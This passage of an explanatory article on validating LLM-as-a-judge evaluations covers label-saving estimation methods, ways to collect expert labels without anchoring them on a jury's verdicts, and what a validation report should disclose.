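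In practice, the savings in labels were usually smaller than the limit. In experiments with MT-Bench and MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, Dorner and colleagues found that the number of labels needed fell by more than half only when leading models judged much weaker ones. Judges have improved since 2024, but so have the systems they grade, and the limit depends on how the two compare.

### Newer ways to stretch the labels

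Choosing items more carefully can reduce the number of expert labels needed. *Metric Match* (Unell, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) does this to estimate how well a judge's scores correlate with human scores. Other models first score every item, and the method measures how well the judge agrees with them on the full set. It then draws 20 random subsets and sends human graders only the one on which the judge's agreement with the other models is closest to the full-set figure.

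Across 15 datasets, this reduced the average estimation error by 18.7% compared with a random subset, and reached the same precision with 32.5% fewer labels. It was less helpful for deciding whether a judge met a minimum standard, where it beat random selection in 65% of comparisons. The estimate isn't guaranteed to be right on average, and Unell and colleagues accepted this in exchange for a smaller typical error. They assume that if a subset represents how well models agree with each other, it also represents how well the judge agrees with people. This might fail for Mao's astronomy labels, where two models agreed with each other far more than with the professional graders. A random sample is safer when the result has to convince a sceptic.

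Another approach limits the judge's error rates to a plausible range. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) uses constrained maximum likelihood, which finds the system failure rate and judge error rates that make the observed labels and verdicts most probable, considering only error rates that fit the expert labels reasonably well. For a judge that passed 12 of 20 good answers, the paper's default limits would keep its estimated sensitivity between about 47% and 71%. These limits stop a handful of unusual labels from pushing the estimate to an extreme.

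The method reduced mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with other methods that treat all items alike. A version that groups items by the judge's confidence reduced it by up to about 30%. Because these errors are squared, the typical error fell by at most about 5% and 16%. The gains were largest when labels were scarce. In exchange, Shen and colleagues accept some bias when the true error rates lie outside the limits, and limits set at 75% confidence will miss a true rate about a quarter of the time. Their formulas show how much bias a given mistake in the limits would cause, but the evaluator can't know how large the mistake is.

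Jain and colleagues reuse labels from older systems to correct the scores of new ones. Their judges typically accepted over 96% of valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of invalid feedback, so they made every system look better than it was. Experts had graded all the feedback from six of the 14 systems. The researchers fitted the equation behind the Rogan–Gladen correction to all 14 judges and 14 systems at once, with a penalty for deviating from the human results where these existed.

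Without any human labels, the largest error was 15.8 points, worse than simple voting. When the researchers used five labelled systems to predict the sixth, the average error was 1.2 points. Guessing that each system matched the average of the other five would have given an average error of only about 2.3 points, because experts accepted similar shares of every system's feedback (86.5% to 95.4%). Grading five of the systems took an estimated 200 hours. The method has no formal guarantee, and like Rogan–Gladen it assumes that judges make errors at the same rates on every system's work.

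An evaluator can also claim agreement with human experts for only some of the verdicts. Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, accept a judge's choice between two answers only when its estimated confidence is high enough, and escalate the rest. They use human-labelled examples to set a cut-off that, with high probability, makes the accepted verdicts match human verdicts at least as often as the user requires. Even if every accepted verdict in the labelled set matched the human one, the set would need 59 of them to support a claim of at least 95% agreement with 95% confidence.

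The guarantee covers average agreement with people on accepted verdicts, for items like the labelled ones. It doesn't ensure that the people are right or that each kind of verdict is equally reliable. If 80% of the accepted verdicts are fails that always match the experts and 20% are passes that match only 75% of the time, overall agreement is still 95%. *Margin-Adaptive Confidence Ranking for Reliable LLM Judgement* points out that the guarantee also relies on people disagreeing less with the judge as its confidence rises, which isn't always the case. The paper proposes training a separate model to estimate confidence. This may rank verdicts more reliably, but judges that share a mistake can all be confident about it, so an evaluator should still have experts grade some of the most confident verdicts.

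### How to collect the labels

All these methods use the expert labels as the reference standard, so the experts need to reach their verdicts independently of the jury. An easy way to lose that independence is to ask the experts whether they agree with the jury's verdict. For example, *RobustMAD* (Arunan, Li and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-5 to score models' answers to questions about photographs of industrial products. Five people saw GPT-5's score and explanation for 370 answers and marked whether they agreed, which they did 93.8% of the time.

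People rarely objected to GPT-5's scores, but this doesn't show what scores they would have given themselves. A person who would have given a 3 may accept a 4 that comes with a plausible explanation. Arunan and colleagues considered blind scoring but rejected it because giving five related scores to each answer is tiring. They chose graders who had not worked on the dataset, but those graders could still be influenced by the scores they saw. Blind graders could have given one overall score instead of five.

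A study of political bias allows a rough comparison between having people review a judge's scores and having them score without seeing any. Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues (2026), in *Poli-Bias*, asked models about pairs of invented conflicts that were identical except that the two countries swapped roles. Claude Opus 4.5 then judged how differently the models treated the two countries, scoring them from 0 to 3 on each of five scales. In an early study, 20 people reviewed scores from an earlier version of this judge and accepted 80.6% of them. The final judge had a weighted kappa of 0.74 with the resulting labels. In a later study, two graders scored 50 pairs without seeing any judge's output, and the kappa was only 0.50. *Poli-Bias* describes the earlier agreement as inflated and uses those labels only to develop the judge.

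However, the drop from 0.74 to 0.50 exaggerates the effect of showing people the scores, because half of the 50 pairs were those on which two LLM judges disagreed most. Claude's kappa with the graders was 0.24 on this half and 0.69 on the other half, a random sample, with an interval from 0.34 to 0.81. The random half is the fairer comparison, and its kappa is close to 0.74. The two studies also used different graders and different pairs.

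Better evidence of anchoring comes from the scores that people changed in the early study. Claude agreed with the full set of labels more closely than a second judge, GLM-4.7 (0.74 against 0.64), but on the 132 labels that people had corrected, Claude agreed less than GLM-4.7 (0.33 against 0.38). Most of Claude's lead therefore came from scores that people had left unchanged, which favoured Claude because a closely related judge had given them.

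In the blind study, Claude gave exactly the same score as a blind grader about 45% of the time and came within one point 91% to 95% of the time. If graders click "agree" on any score within one point of their own, a judge could therefore appear to match their scores exactly about twice as often as it does.

Experts should therefore see the task, the rubric and the work, but not the jury's verdict or the name of the system that produced it. A well-known name can raise expectations. Cases with disputed and agreed verdicts should come in random order, without labels, because experts who know a verdict is disputed may look harder for a fault.

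Graders should also be independent of the people who hope the judge will pass. *DyMT-ESB* (Hida, Kaneko and colleagues, 2026) had three people label 125 chatbot responses for social bias without seeing each other's answers. Their agreement was 0.76 on Gwet's AC1, a chance-corrected measure suited to data where one label is much more common than the others, and the judge's agreement with their majority was 0.70. But all three had co-written the paper and knew its definition of bias unusually well, so outside graders might agree less with each other and with the judge.

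Two experts should grade each item, and a third can grade just the items on which they differ. For pass/fail verdicts, this gives the same result as a majority vote of three. If each expert is wrong on 10% of criteria, independently, the final label is wrong on 2.8%, and each criterion needs an average of 2.18 gradings instead of three. The 130 criteria in the example would need about 283 gradings. At ten minutes each, that is 47 hours, or about $23,600 at the $500 an hour that Unell and colleagues cite as the top rate for oncologists. Having three experts grade all 429 criteria would cost about $107,000.

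The experts should record their verdicts separately before discussing them. They can then correct oversights and flag criteria that are ambiguous or allow more than one reasonable verdict. The evaluator should keep the original verdicts, because agreement after discussion is weak evidence of how reproducible the labels are.

An evaluator may also want to show experts the jury's reasons at the end, in case they contain something the experts missed. Experts should then re-examine the labels that contradict the jury's verdicts and a random sample of those that match, because reopening only the contradictory labels would repeat the mistake of discrepant resolution. The evaluator should report accuracy before and after this review.

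Researchers should test a jury on labels they did not use to design it. Jain and colleagues tried a rule that rejects feedback if at least four of the 14 judges object. Its largest error was 2.8 points, compared with 4.8 for a majority vote. But they chose the number four using the same six labelled systems on which they measured the error, so the rule might do worse on other systems. Abboud and colleagues avoided this problem in their blind study by fixing the judge and the analysis plan before anyone began grading.

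### What a validation report should disclose

Where the labels come from can change what every figure in a report means. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) tests judges on 54 folders of code. Human experts scored 15, and a model adjusted to match those experts scored the other 39. The paper discloses that its agreement figures therefore mostly measure agreement with a model. Without that disclosure, a reader would reasonably assume that experts had scored all 54.

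A validation report should at least state:

- who graded the work, what qualified them, how many people graded each item, and whether any of them helped to build the judge;
- whether the graders could see the jury's verdict, each other's verdicts or the name of the system;
- how many disputed and agreed verdicts the full set contained, how many of each the experts graded, and how the evaluator chose them;
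- the counts of passes and fails by jury and experts, separately for disputed and agreed verdicts, so that readers can apply the weights and calculate sensitivity and specificity themselves;
- how often the experts agreed before discussion, and what happened to ambiguous criteria;
- margins of error that allow for several verdicts coming from the same task;
- the exact version of each judge, the prompts, the voting rule and the labels used to tune them;
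- the assumptions behind any corrected score, including whether the labels came from the same system's work.

Publishing the individual labels is better still, because other researchers can then recalculate the results or question particular verdicts. Abboud and colleagues published their blind graders' annotations, the judges' assessments and the analysis plan with their paper. This lets readers separate the random half of the sample from the disputed half and see that a kappa of 0.50 doesn't describe either half.
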